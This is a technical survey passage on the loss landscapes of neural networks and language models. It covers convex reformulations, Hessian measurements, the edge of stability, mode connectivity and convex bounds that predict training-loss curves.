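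The single ReLU unit trained on $x=1$, $y=1$ shows the benefit of the convex version. Suppose the unit has an adjustable outgoing weight, the loss is half the squared error, and weight decay is applied with $\beta=0.1$. If gradient descent starts with an incoming weight of $-1$, the unit stays off while both weights shrink to zero, and the objective ends at 0.5. In the convex version, only the "on" pattern matters, and the task is to minimise $\frac12(p-q-1)^2+0.1(p+q)$ with $p$ and $q$ at least zero. The solution is $p=0.9$ and $q=0$, so both weights of the unit are about 0.95 and the objective is 0.095.

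The number of patterns largely determines how much computation the convex problem takes. Each example divides the space of incoming weights in two, and if $X$ has rank $r$, the number of patterns grows roughly like $r(n/r)^r$. For 1,000 examples, there are at most 2,000 patterns when the rank is 2, but up to about $5\times10^{21}$ when it is 10. For a fixed rank, the number grows only as a power of $n$. But the rank can be as large as the number of input features, and a typical language model represents each word with thousands of features.

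In practice, researchers therefore draw random vectors $u$, record their patterns and solve the convex problem with those patterns alone. Feng and Pilanci cite a 2022 proof that this sampling can leave the solution unchanged under mild conditions, and a 2024 proof that the difference is otherwise negligible. The sampled problem is still convex, so a solver can find its global minimum and check how close its current answer is to that minimum. But the minimum may lie above that of the full problem. Ruling this out requires showing that adding any omitted pattern would not lower the minimum, which is again the NP-hard search for a useful new unit.

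When the reformulation includes all patterns, it restores three guarantees: it has no bad local minima, solvers converge at guaranteed rates, and we can check how far a candidate's objective value is from the minimum. The error of the solver that Feng and Pilanci use falls like $1/k$ after $k$ steps, which is slower than a geometric rate. The problem may have several solutions. With squared error, they all give the same outputs on the training data but can differ on new inputs.

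### Realistic widths and transformers

Recent work has reduced the widths needed for a local PL inequality. Aich and colleagues prove this inequality for networks of finite width, using the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel at initialisation. Their PL constant is this eigenvalue minus the most it could fall within a given region. They have to assume that training stays in that region to obtain a geometric convergence rate at a fixed step size.

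In Aich and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, this assumption failed for a network of width 1,024 trained with a step size of 0.001. The weights moved a distance of 1.870 and the measured PL ratio got worse. Halving the step size reduced the movement to 0.158 and gave the best ratio in the study. The ratio also stayed positive for a convolutional network trained on a subset of small photographs with three seeds. However, they used the final loss of each run as their estimate of the lowest possible loss, so we cannot tell from these ratios whether the final loss was the global minimum.

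Large language models may be unable to fit their training data exactly, because the data can impose about as many constraints as the models have weights. For such models, Liu and colleagues propose requiring the PL\* inequality only until the loss falls to some threshold. Gradient descent then reaches roughly that threshold at a geometric rate. They conjecture that many large systems behave this way up to the point where training stops, but they do not prove it for transformers.

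The convex reformulation has been applied to language models only by adding a network to an already trained model. Feng and Pilanci's method, COALA, trains a two-layer network on features from a language model whose weights stay fixed, so its guarantees cover only the added network.

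## Measurements of curvature and connected minima in real training

Most networks in use meet none of the conditions in these theorems, so researchers study them by measurement. They estimate the curvature of the loss at weights reached during training, plot the loss along lines and planes, and look for low-loss paths between trained networks. Their most surprising finding is that in many training runs the curvature adjusts to the step size, whereas the classical advice is to choose a step size that suits the curvature.

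### What the measurements can miss

The full Hessian is too large to store, so researchers work with its products with vectors. They can compute the product with a vector $v$ from two nearby gradients:

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla f(w+\epsilon v)-\nabla f(w-\epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}.$$

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) used this formula on open language models with up to 100 billion weights.

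The Lanczos method estimates the Hessian's eigenvalues from Hessian-vector products. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies by the Hessian, keeping only the part of each result that is perpendicular to the earlier vectors. After $k$ products, this gives a $k\times k$ matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of the Hessian. The method also estimates what share of the Hessian's eigenvalues each one represents. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, checked the method against exact eigenvalues on a network with 15,910 weights and found an extremely close match.

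The method finds the largest and the most negative eigenvalues first and those near zero last. As a rule of thumb, $k$ products resolve eigenvalues down to about $1/k^2$ of the largest. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) computed 1,200 products for a language model with 150 million weights, which took about 750 gigabytes of memory. They note that studies of much larger models, including Granziol and Juarev's, used only 10 to 20 products and so resolved the small eigenvalues poorly. A small negative eigenvalue may also be a rounding error, since Granziol and Juarev put the typical error of a product at about 0.00001 with 32-bit numbers but 0.01 with a common 16-bit format.

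Plots of the loss along a random line or plane can fail to show even large eigenvalues. The curvature along a random direction is usually close to the average of all the eigenvalues. If a million-weight network has one eigenvalue of $-100$ and all the others are 0.01, the average is about 0.0099, so the plot curves gently upward even though the loss falls steeply in one direction.

Plots have also misled researchers about real networks. In 2018, Li and colleagues published two-dimensional plots suggesting that residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it, make the loss much smoother. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the Hessians of a 32-layer network with and without these connections and found that removing them moved all the eigenvalues towards zero, the opposite of what the plots suggested.

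### Curvature during training

Ghorbani and colleagues followed the 32-layer network, which has 460,000 weights, as it trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1 per cent of the run. After that, more than 99.99 per cent of the eigenvalues were close to zero. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) had already reported that eigenvalues concentrate at zero in much smaller networks during training. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) found that the negative eigenvalues that remained at the end of training were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones.

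This fits the formula for the Hessian of squared error, in which the only source of downward curvature shrinks as the errors shrink. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) predicted that the negative eigenvalues are proportional to the training loss, and its experiment confirmed a linear relationship.

The negative eigenvalues of the Hessian need not shrink if a network cannot fit its data. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the negative eigenvalues at the end of training were almost as large in total as the positive ones, at 0.434 against 0.449 on their scale.

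The loss is convex only if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at any setting of the weights, so having mostly positive eigenvalues is not enough. Even a small negative eigenvalue can matter, because a curvature of $-0.001$ that persists over a distance of 10 lowers the loss by 0.05.

The many eigenvalues near zero are a problem for the checkable gap. On a convex quadratic with positive eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, let $g_i$ be the part of the gradient along the $i$-th eigenvector. The excess loss is then

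$$\sum_i \frac{g_i^2}{2\lambda_i},$$

so a tiny gradient along a nearly flat direction can account for a lot of excess loss. Meterez and colleagues measured these terms in a convex approximation to their language model's loss. Ordered from the steepest direction to the flattest, the terms fell only like $i^{-0.1}$ to $i^{-0.2}$ in the part of the tail that they could resolve. If this held for all directions, the steepest 1 per cent would contain only about 2 per cent of the excess loss.

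The largest eigenvalue alone does not determine training speed either. Batch normalisation rescales the inputs to a network's units, usually with averages computed from the current batch. Ghorbani and colleagues trained one network with these averages and another with averages over the whole data set. The largest eigenvalue was about the same in both, but the second network trained much more slowly. Its Hessian had a few eigenvalues far above all the others. A step small enough to remain stable in those directions makes little progress in the rest, which is consistent with the convex rate $1-m/M$.

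Positive eigenvalues do not always dominate in language models. Adam gives each weight its own step size, so the relevant curvature is that of the rescaled loss. Meterez and colleagues found that the negative eigenvalues of this rescaled curvature were as large in magnitude as the positive ones with batches of 64 sequences, and significantly larger with batches of 1,024. The negative eigenvalues came almost entirely from the weights that feed the hidden units of the transformer's feed-forward layers. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is hidden units that are almost never active, because Adam divides by the recent size of their gradients, which is close to zero.

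Even so, a convex approximation can predict part of a run. Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss with a quadratic that leaves out the negative part of the Hessian, trained on it for the next 10 per cent of the run, and compared the results with real training. They counted a prediction as good while it was within 10 per cent of the true fall in loss. With a batch size of 64, predictions made halfway through training failed almost immediately, but those made after 80 per cent of training stayed good for another 5.2 per cent of the run. This suggests that late in training the loss behaves for a while as if it were convex around the current weights, though there could still be much lower losses elsewhere.

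### The edge of stability

Gradient descent with step size $h$ diverges on a quadratic whose sharpness exceeds $2/h$, so classical theory assumes that sharpness stays below this limit throughout training. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and co-authors found that when networks train on the full data set at every step, sharpness typically rises to the limit and then stays near it. They called this regime the edge of stability.

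*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run of a small image model trained with a step size of 0.01. The limit on sharpness was therefore 200, and the sharpness reached it at about step 2,900. The weights then began to bounce back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, and the loss rose. But training did not diverge. The sharpness suddenly fell below 200, the bouncing died down, and the cycle began again. The loss still fell over the whole run. Nobody has yet explained why sharpness tends to rise.

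The two-weight network shows how bouncing can lower the sharpness. At a global minimum $(a,1/a)$ the sharpness is $a^2+1/a^2$. With a step size of 0.2 the limit is 10, so for positive weights only the minima with $a$ between about 0.32 and 3.15 are stable. Suppose that a run starts at $(3.5, 0.3)$, very close to a minimum with a sharpness of about 12.3:

| Step | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
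| 0 | 3.50 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 3.50 | 0.35 | 0.026 |
| 8 | 3.47 | 0.57 | 0.490 |
| 11 | 3.05 | −0.32 | 1.944 |
| 14 | 2.63 | 0.54 | 0.094 |
| 20 | 2.59 | 0.39 | 0.000001 |

The run leaves the nearby minimum, and its loss rises more than a thousandfold before the run settles at another minimum, where the sharpness is about 6.9. With very small steps, it would have ended near $(3.50, 0.29)$. Both end points have zero loss, so both are global minima, and the step size determined which one the run reached.

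This happens because each step multiplies $w_1^2-w_2^2$ by $1-h^2e^2$, where $e=w_1w_2-1$ is the error. Very small steps leave this difference almost unchanged, but large oscillations reduce it, and minima with a smaller difference are flatter. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) extends the sharpness formula to wider linear networks with one hidden layer. The sum of the squares of the two weight matrices' largest singular values approximates the sharpness more closely as training progresses.

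Damian and co-authors explained the general mechanism in 2023 and called it self-stabilisation. Let $u$ be the steepest direction, $S$ the sharpness and $x$ the current displacement along $u$ from the centre $\bar w$ of the bouncing. Then

$$\nabla f(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla f(\bar w)+xSu+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w).$$

The second term changes sign with $x$ and causes the bouncing. The third term has the same sign on both sides of the centre, so every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and larger bounces move them further. Nothing in the two-weight network raises the sharpness again, but in larger networks the ordinary gradient usually does, so the sharpness stays near the limit.

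The guarantee that every step lowers the loss therefore fails in ordinary training. It requires a curvature bound $M$ known in advance, but the curvature along the training path depends on the step size.

### Models of the average path

Cohen and colleagues model the average path instead of every bounce. Their central flow is a smooth curve that follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-h\Big[\nabla f(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\Big],$$

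where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the bounces. Below the limit, $\sigma^2$ is zero. At the limit, they choose it so that the sharpness stays at exactly $2/h$, which removes the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. When several eigenvalues reach the limit together, a matrix replaces $\sigma^2$.

Along this curve the loss falls steadily, and the bounces account for the temporary rises in the observed loss. In experiments on several kinds of network, the central flow accurately predicted the long-term path of gradient descent. But the derivation is informal, covers only training on the full data set, and takes the sharpness limit from observation instead of deriving it.

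Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, derives the limit from three linked equations. The centre of the bouncing follows the average of the gradients at its two ends, and the direction of the bouncing turns towards the steepest one. Its size $x$ follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\Big(S-\frac2h\Big)x,$$

so the bounces grow above the limit and shrink below it. Since they take time to grow, the sharpness first overshoots and then oscillates around $2/h$, as it does in real gradient descent. The central flow holds it at the limit from the start.

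Edge Flow also suggests a way to reduce the spikes in loss that occur when the sharpness reaches its limit. In Marion's test on 400 images, taking finer steps for the centre of the bouncing suppressed the spike, and the sharpness still settled near its limit. Marion suggests that adding a little noise along the steepest direction could also make large-scale training more stable, but the experiments used only full-batch training on small subsets of CIFAR-10.

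Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, connect the central flow to their own earlier model, rod flow, which treats two consecutive positions as the ends of a moving rod. They derive both from a function of two positions $w$ and $w'$:

$$f(w)+f(w')-\frac{1}{2h}\|w-w'\|^2 .$$

Its gradient is zero exactly where gradient descent stands still or alternates between two points. Rod flow averages only over the bounce from one step to the next, while the central flow also averages over the slower swings of the sharpness around its limit. Regis and Chewi also correct an error in the original rod flow and extend both models to Adam and to AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay. These models describe the path training takes, but none guarantees that training ends at a global minimum.

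### Language models and batch size

Language models train on batches, which add random noise to each step. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) divides an estimate of the highest stable learning rate by the learning rate actually used. A ratio near 1 means training is at the edge of stability. The ratio falls towards 1 as batches grow. Very high learning rates push it well below 1, and those runs end with a higher loss.

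Noise from sampling examples can make training unstable even when the learning rate is low enough for full-batch gradient descent to converge. Suppose two training examples have losses 0 and $w^2$. Their average has a curvature of 1, so with a learning rate of 1.2, full-batch gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $-0.2$ at each step and quickly converges. If each step instead uses one example chosen at random, the step multiplies $w$ by either 1 or $-1.4$, and the run diverges.

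Meterez and colleagues looked for this kind of instability by varying the learning rate and batch size from a quarter to four times their original values. They conclude that most language model training happens at some edge of stability. With large batches, this is the edge that Cohen and co-authors found, while with small and medium batches, noise determines the edge. But they tested a convex quadratic with Adam's scaling held fixed, and they had to remove the most extreme 1 per cent of text sequences because otherwise a single spike made training diverge at almost every setting.

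### Paths between separately trained networks

Two training runs from different random weights usually end far apart, and the loss can be high on the straight line between them. But Garipov et al. (2018) and Draxler et al. (2018) found other paths between such networks along which the loss hardly changes, a property known as mode connectivity. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi, Wang et al., 2019) reports that two straight segments can be enough. Researchers can look for such a path by training the point where the segments meet so that the loss is low along both. If the search fails, a path may still exist.

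In the two-weight network, any path from $(1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$ must cross a point where one weight is zero, and the loss there is one half. With a second hidden unit, a path can avoid this rise in loss. The units have incoming weights $b_1,b_2$ and outgoing weights $a_1,a_2$, so the output is $a_1b_1+a_2b_2$. The path starts at $a_1=b_1=1$, with the second unit's weights at zero.

1. Raise $b_2$ to 1. The output does not change, because $a_2$ is zero.
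2. Lower $a_1$ to 0 while raising $a_2$ to 1 at the same rate.
3. Change $b_1$ to $-1$, which has no effect because $a_1$ is now zero.
4. Lower $a_1$ to $-1$ while lowering $a_2$ back to 0, and then return $b_2$ to 0.

The output is 1 and the loss zero throughout.

Kuditipudi and colleagues prove a similar result for deep ReLU networks with spare units. Suppose that, in each of two trained networks, one can switch off half the units in the hidden layers and rescale the rest without raising the loss by more than $\epsilon$. Then a path connects the two networks along which the loss never exceeds that of the worse one by more than $\epsilon$. The path consists of straight segments, and their number grows in proportion to the depth. Under a stronger assumption about how well the networks tolerate noise, ten segments are enough.

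Kuditipudi and colleagues also construct a network with more weights than it needs whose global minima are not all connected by low-loss paths. Mode connectivity is therefore a property of the solutions that training tends to find. It does not show that these solutions are optimal, since a whole connected region can lie above the lowest possible loss. They stress that connectivity also does not imply that a local search can find a global minimum efficiently.

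Part of the barrier on the straight line comes from the order of the hidden units. The barrier between the two versions of the absolute-value network, for example, disappears once their units are in the same order. Ainsworth and colleagues showed that reordering units can also produce a low-loss straight line between independently trained networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies found this also requires very wide networks, such as a ResNet-20 (a 20-layer image network) at 32 times its usual width. The paper itself found that widening the networks makes a low-loss straight line much more likely.

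Transformers have more symmetries to match. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reorders the feed-forward units and attention heads, and rotates the vectors passed between layers. Some transformers contain several alternative subnetworks called experts, and *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) matches the experts first and then the units inside them. It consistently found low-loss straight lines between fine-tuned models, including some with experts in only the first layer. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) extends such tests to 12-layer image transformers and 12-layer GPT-2 models, which are small by current standards.

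A different experiment starts from one trained language model and changes its weights in random directions. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that performance stayed nearly constant within a region around the trained weights, which it calls a basin, and collapsed outside it. Larger models had clearer basins. The size of a basin depended on the ability tested, and in the Llama and Qwen models the basin for safety was larger than the one for coding.

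The flat floor and steep walls come partly from scoring each answer as right or wrong. If the probability of the right answer to a yes-or-no question falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still prefers that answer and its score doesn't change, but the logarithmic loss used in training rises from 0.11 to 0.51. The paper confirms that the landscape is smooth when the benchmark measures likelihood. Measurements along random directions also reveal little about the worst direction, so a wide safety basin does not show that fine-tuning will leave the model's safety behaviour intact.

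### Flat minima and generalisation

Many researchers have argued that networks at flat minima generalise better to new data. If new data shift the loss surface slightly, the loss should rise less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues found that training with large batches tended to end at sharper minima and to give worse test results.

Dinh and co-authors objected in 2017 that sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. In the two-weight network, the minimum at $(10,0.1)$ is about 50 times as sharp as the one at $(1,1)$ but does equally well on any data. ReLU networks can be rescaled in the same way. Sharpness in this sense therefore cannot determine how well a network generalises.

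One response is to measure each change in a weight relative to the weight's size. At $(a,1/a)$ this multiplies the rows and columns of the Hessian by $a$ and $1/a$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1/a^2&1\\1&a^2\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

After this adjustment, the largest eigenvalue is 2 at every global minimum. The adjusted measure, called adaptive sharpness, therefore avoids the rescaling objection, but that does not show that it predicts test results.

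Large comparisons disagree about whether sharpness predicts generalisation. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image networks in 2019 and found that some sharpness measures were among the best predictors. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness did not predict generalisation well in larger image models and a language model, and was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper solutions did better on data from a different source than the training data.

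The edge of stability is a possible explanation. If the learning rate limits sharpness and also affects generalisation in other ways, sharpness and generalisation can be correlated without one causing the other. However, the link between learning rate and sharpness also varies. When Ghorbani and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training with random batches, they expected larger eigenvalues, but the large ones shrank substantially.

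## Experiments that predict training loss from convex theory

No theorem of convex optimisation covers the training of a language model, but researchers can still test whether the theory's formulas predict what happens in real runs. Several groups have done this with a bound on the loss at the last step of stochastic gradient descent, and the agreement is surprisingly close. However, these results concern only the guarantee of how fast training converges, and they support using the bound as a forecast rather than a guarantee.

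### The bound for the last step

The classical bound $RG/\sqrt t$ applies to the average of the points a run has visited, whereas engineers normally keep the last one. Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements*, proved a bound for the last point under any learning-rate schedule. Let $h_t$ be the learning rate at step $t$ and $D$ the distance from the starting weights to a minimiser. Let $G^2$ be an upper limit on the average squared length of the random-batch gradients. If the loss is convex, then after $T$ steps

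$$\mathbb E f(w_T)-f^*\le\frac{D^2}{2\sum_{t=1}^T h_t}+\frac{G^2}{2}\left(h_T+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{h_t^2}{h_{t+1}+\dots+h_T}\right).$$

This is a simplified form, which follows from an identity in Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*.

The first term accounts for the starting distance. It shrinks as the sum of the learning rates grows, because that sum limits how far the run can travel. The second term accounts for the error that the steps introduce. A step of size $h_t$ can overshoot or follow a misleading batch, which adds an error proportional to $h_t^2G^2$. The formula divides this error by the sum of the remaining learning rates, since later steps can correct it, though almost none remain to correct an error near the end of the run.

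With a constant learning rate and 10,000 steps, the last 100 steps account for about 57 per cent of the second term. If the rate falls linearly to zero, they account for about 1 per cent. Defazio and colleagues point out that linear decay imitates averaging. A gradient from halfway through a run affects only half of the points in an average, so averaging gives it half weight, as linear decay does.

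Bu and colleagues work out the best peak rate and the resulting bound for several schedules, ignoring terms that become negligible in long runs. For $D=G=1$ and 10,000 steps, their formulas give these values:

| Schedule | Best peak rate | Bound on excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0033 | 0.030 |
| Constant, then linear cooldown over the last 20% | 0.0051 | 0.022 |
| Cosine (a smooth fall along half a cosine wave) | 0.0097 | 0.021 |
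| Linear decay | 0.0100 | 0.020 |

The constant schedule does worse because its bound is $DG\sqrt{\ln T/T}$, while the bounds for the other three fall like $1/\sqrt T$. These values are useful for comparing schedules but are a poor guide to the actual loss. For linear decay alone, Defazio and colleagues prove a bound of $DG/\sqrt T$, or 0.010 here, which is the best possible worst-case guarantee for losses of this kind.

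The convex ranking of learning-rate schedules carries over to neural networks fairly well. Defazio and colleagues compared schedules on ten deep-learning tasks. On ImageNet, a constant rate gave a test error of 33.0 per cent, while linear decay gave 23.1 per cent. Linear decay matched or beat cosine on every task except an image transformer, where it was 0.3 percentage points worse.

### Loss curves of language models

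Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared the bound with real loss curves throughout training. The curves came from a Llama-style language model with 210 million weights, trained with AdamW. Some runs used a cosine schedule. Others used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant and then falls. Schaipp and colleagues set $D$ and $G$ to 1 in the bound and fitted nothing, so the comparison covers the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

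The real loss curves drop suddenly once the cooldown begins, and so does the bound. In the 10,000-step example with a peak rate of 0.0051, the bound falls from 0.039 at step 8,000, when the cooldown starts, to 0.022 at the end. Nearly all of this fall comes from the second term, because the final steps are small and add little error.

The bound also puts the best peak rate for cosine at about twice the best rate for the cooldown schedule. In real runs, the best rates were 0.001 for cosine and 0.0005 for cooldown. The bound predicts that the best rate falls like $1/\sqrt T$ with run length $T$, which Schaipp and colleagues say matches earlier measurements. It also predicts that the best cooldown takes up the whole run, which is linear decay, if one tunes the peak rate for each cooldown length, but that a shorter cooldown can be better if the peak rate is fixed. Real runs show both patterns.

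Only a bound on the last step reproduces the curves. Textbooks more often bound the best loss reached so far:

$$\min_{t\le T}\mathbb E f(w_t)-f^*\le\frac{D^2+G^2\sum_{t=1}^T h_t^2}{2\sum_{t=1}^T h_t}.$$

Schaipp and colleagues repeated the comparison with this bound, and the shapes no longer matched. In the same 10,000-step example, the bound falls only from 0.0147 to 0.0133 during the cooldown. It divides every step's error by the total of all the learning rates, so an error just before the end counts no more than an early one. The agreement therefore depends on which bound from convex theory is used.

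An upper bound could have the right shape by accident if the true loss were far below it. To check for this, Schaipp and colleagues computed the worst-case loss on convex problems for a range of step counts up to 60, and found the same drop during the cooldown. The loss also dropped during the cooldown when they ran gradient descent on a convex problem with two weights, using the largest of 20 absolute errors as the loss. The drop therefore doesn't require a neural network or a non-convex loss.

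The drop in the bound seems to require gradients that stay large, as they do on $|w|$, where only smaller steps bring the weight closer to zero. When Schaipp and colleagues assumed that the gradients shrink towards zero during training, the drop was no longer clearly visible. In real training, gradients computed on random batches can stay large even where the full gradient is small.

### Setting learning rates with the bound

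Using a formula to improve new runs is more impressive than showing that it resembles old loss curves. Schaipp and colleagues tried to use the bound to extend runs of 50,000 steps to 100,000 or 200,000, with models of 124 million and 210 million weights. Longer runs need lower learning rates, so they multiplied the old rate by a factor calculated from the bound, which was 0.525 for the doubled run and 0.375 for the quadrupled one. The first factor is lower than $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, because the first 40,000 steps have already run at a rate too high for the longer schedule.

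The adjusted runs ended with a validation loss (the loss on held-out text) about 0.01 lower than the unadjusted ones. Schaipp and colleagues estimate that the unadjusted runs would have needed 6 to 7 per cent more training to make up this small difference. After the adjustment, the loss fell more slowly than the bound implied.

Schaipp and colleagues also used the bound to convert the best learning rate for one schedule into the best rate for another. By this calculation, switching from a 20 per cent cooldown to linear decay should roughly double the best rate. It roughly doubled in a sweep over the 124-million-weight model, where the linear-decay run reached a loss of 2.9535, against 2.9660 for the best run with a 20 per cent cooldown. The evidence is weaker than this close match suggests, because the sweep had only one run per setting and so cannot show how much the result would vary with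 the seed. The sweep also covered only four peak learning rates, and they estimated the best rate by fitting a curve that took its form from the bound and had three adjustable constants.

### Fitting the formula to a run

Bu and colleagues moved from comparing shapes to predicting loss values. They kept the formula for the last-step bound but estimated $D$, $G$ and the final loss from data. In their main test, they fitted these three numbers to the first half of a training run, then predicted the loss in the second half from the learning rates used there.

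They did this for ResNet18, an image network, trained on ImageNet with stochastic gradient descent and with AdamW. They also did it for GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on web text with AdamW and with a variant of Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. One schedule raised and lowered the learning rate five times, and the predicted loss rose and fell with it. $R^2$, the share of the variation in loss that the prediction accounts for, was at least 0.95 in every case.

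Even with an $R^2$ of 0.95, prediction errors can be large enough to matter in practice. If the recorded losses have a standard deviation of 0.2, the typical error can be about 0.045, several times the 0.01 gain that Schaipp and colleagues obtained from a better schedule.

For the loss at the end of a run, Bu and colleagues use a simpler formula. If the peak rate is a constant divided by $\sqrt T$ and the schedule is a suitable one, such as cosine, then

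$$f(w_T)\approx L_\infty+\frac{Q}{\sqrt T},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that longer and longer runs tend towards and $Q$ depends on the constant. They tested this in 240 runs of GPT-2 models with 0.1, 1 and 7 billion weights, lasting from 100 to 500,000 steps. The losses fell on a straight line when plotted against $1/\sqrt T$, from about 2,500 steps onwards. Bu and colleagues report that the line extrapolates to runs about 80 times as long.

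They also report extrapolating by a factor of 70 in model size. Mainly the learning rate carries over, which they tuned at 0.1 billion weights and reused at 7 billion. $L_\infty$ and $Q$ still depend on the model's size.

The straight line also fits older data that Bu and colleagues did not produce. For the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022 to study how loss depends on model size and data, $R^2$ was at least 0.978 at every size. The fit for the largest model, with 12.56 billion weights, is weak evidence because it uses only three points and a straight line has two adjustable parameters.

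A different formula fits much the same data. Besiroglu and co-authors, who reconstructed the Chinchilla losses in 2024, fitted a law in which the data-dependent part of the loss is proportional to the number of training tokens to the power −0.37, rather than the convex −0.5. Under this law, making a run 80 times as long divides that part by about 5 instead of about 9. A good fit over the measured range therefore cannot establish that the convex exponent is correct.

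Researchers also disagree about how the best learning rate scales with the length of the run. Bu and colleagues divide the rate by a power of the run length and fix the exponent at 0.5, as convex theory prescribes, but they list published estimates of 0.125 and of values between 0.32 and 0.70. Other published rules do not change the rate with run length. For a run 80 times as long, an exponent of 0.125 divides the best rate by 1.7, and 0.7 divides it by 21.

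### What the fitted formula gives up

In the theorem, $D$ is a distance and $G$ limits the size of a gradient. In principle, one could measure both on a convex problem and obtain a guarantee before training starts. Bu and colleagues explicitly drop these meanings and choose the values of $D$ and $G$ that best fit the curve, so the real loss can rise above the prediction.

The theorem also covers only plain stochastic gradient descent. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply to AdamW or Muon, even on a convex loss. This matters because Adam can drift away from the minimum of a convex loss, as in the example with rare hard pushes. Schaipp and colleagues narrowed the gap by proving a similar bound for mirror descent, a family of methods that use a different measure of distance. They also found the same drop and the same factor of two when training an image network by stochastic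 gradient descent with momentum.

Convexity itself is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the proof does not use it everywhere. It compares points on the training path with a minimiser $w^*$ and with earlier points on the path. Bu and colleagues note that two weaker conditions are enough:

$$f(w_t)-f(w^*)\le\nabla f(w_t)^\top(w_t-w^*),$$

$$f(w_t)-f(w_s)\le\nabla f(w_t)^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

The first condition, star-convexity along the path, requires the tangent at each visited point to pass at or below the loss at $w^*$. The second requires the same for pairs of visited points. Neither restricts the loss at points the run doesn't visit.

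The two-weight network shows how a non-convex loss can come to satisfy both conditions. A run from $(0.1,0.1)$ moves along the diagonal towards $(1,1)$. With $(1,1)$ as $w^*$, the first condition holds only once both weights reach one third. The second holds for all pairs of points visited after the weights pass about 0.58. Bu and colleagues similarly claim that networks start to behave like convex problems after a short period of training. They cite a 2019 study by Zhou and co-authors, which reported that stochastic gradient descent on networks follows a star-convex path. But Bu and colleagues say they do not know why networks behave this way or how many steps it takes them to start.

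### Why the fit cannot identify a global minimum

Bu and colleagues replace $f^*$ with $L_\infty$, the loss that the run tends towards. They do not claim that this is the lowest possible loss, and it can be the loss at a bad local minimum, so the fit does not restore the checkable gap.

Take a single weight and the loss

$$f(w)=\min\big(|w|+5,\ |w-100|\big).$$

A loss can equal $|w|+5$ near the interval from $w=0$ to $w=1$ and still have its global minimum, zero, at $w=100$. A run that starts at $w=1$ with small steps moves toward $w=0$, where the loss is 5. The loss is convex near this path, so the last-step bound holds with $D=G=1$ and with 5 in place of $f^*$. Removing the minimum at $w=100$ would not change the recorded losses, so its existence cannot be inferred from any formula fitted to them.

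In Bu and colleagues' results, the fitted limit $L_\infty$ is better understood as an estimate of the loss that a particular training recipe approaches than as the lowest loss the model can reach. The lowest loss of a given model on given data does not depend on the batch size, but when they reduced the batch size from 512 to 64 and changed nothing else, the fitted limit rose from 2.830 to 2.967. Among the Chinchilla models, their fitted limit is 2.016 with 3 billion weights and 2.106 with 4.5 billion, although a larger model can generally do at least as well as a smaller one. $L_\infty$ can help someone decide whether a longer run is worthwhile, but a different recipe might still reach a much lower loss.

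The forecast applies only to training loss. Bu and colleagues trained an image network for up to 820 passes over CIFAR-10, and its training loss kept following the $1/\sqrt T$ line. Its test loss stopped following the line once the network overfitted, for instance after 50 passes.

An earlier attempt to apply the theory also failed where networks overfit. Defazio and colleagues used the gradient sizes from one run to compute a better schedule for the next, which improved on linear decay in five of their ten tasks. But on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the networks classified every training image correctly by the end, and their gradients shrank towards zero. The formula therefore produced rapidly growing steps, and training diverged. Defazio and colleagues add that no general guarantee for the last step is possible without convexity.

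### Other explanations of the cooldown drop

In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain the drop in loss during the cooldown by comparing the shape of the loss to a steep valley with a river running along the bottom. At a high learning rate, the weights move quickly downstream, but random batches also bounce them between the hillsides, which keeps the loss high. The cooldown ends the bouncing and the weights sink to the river, where the lower loss mostly reflects progress made before the cooldown.

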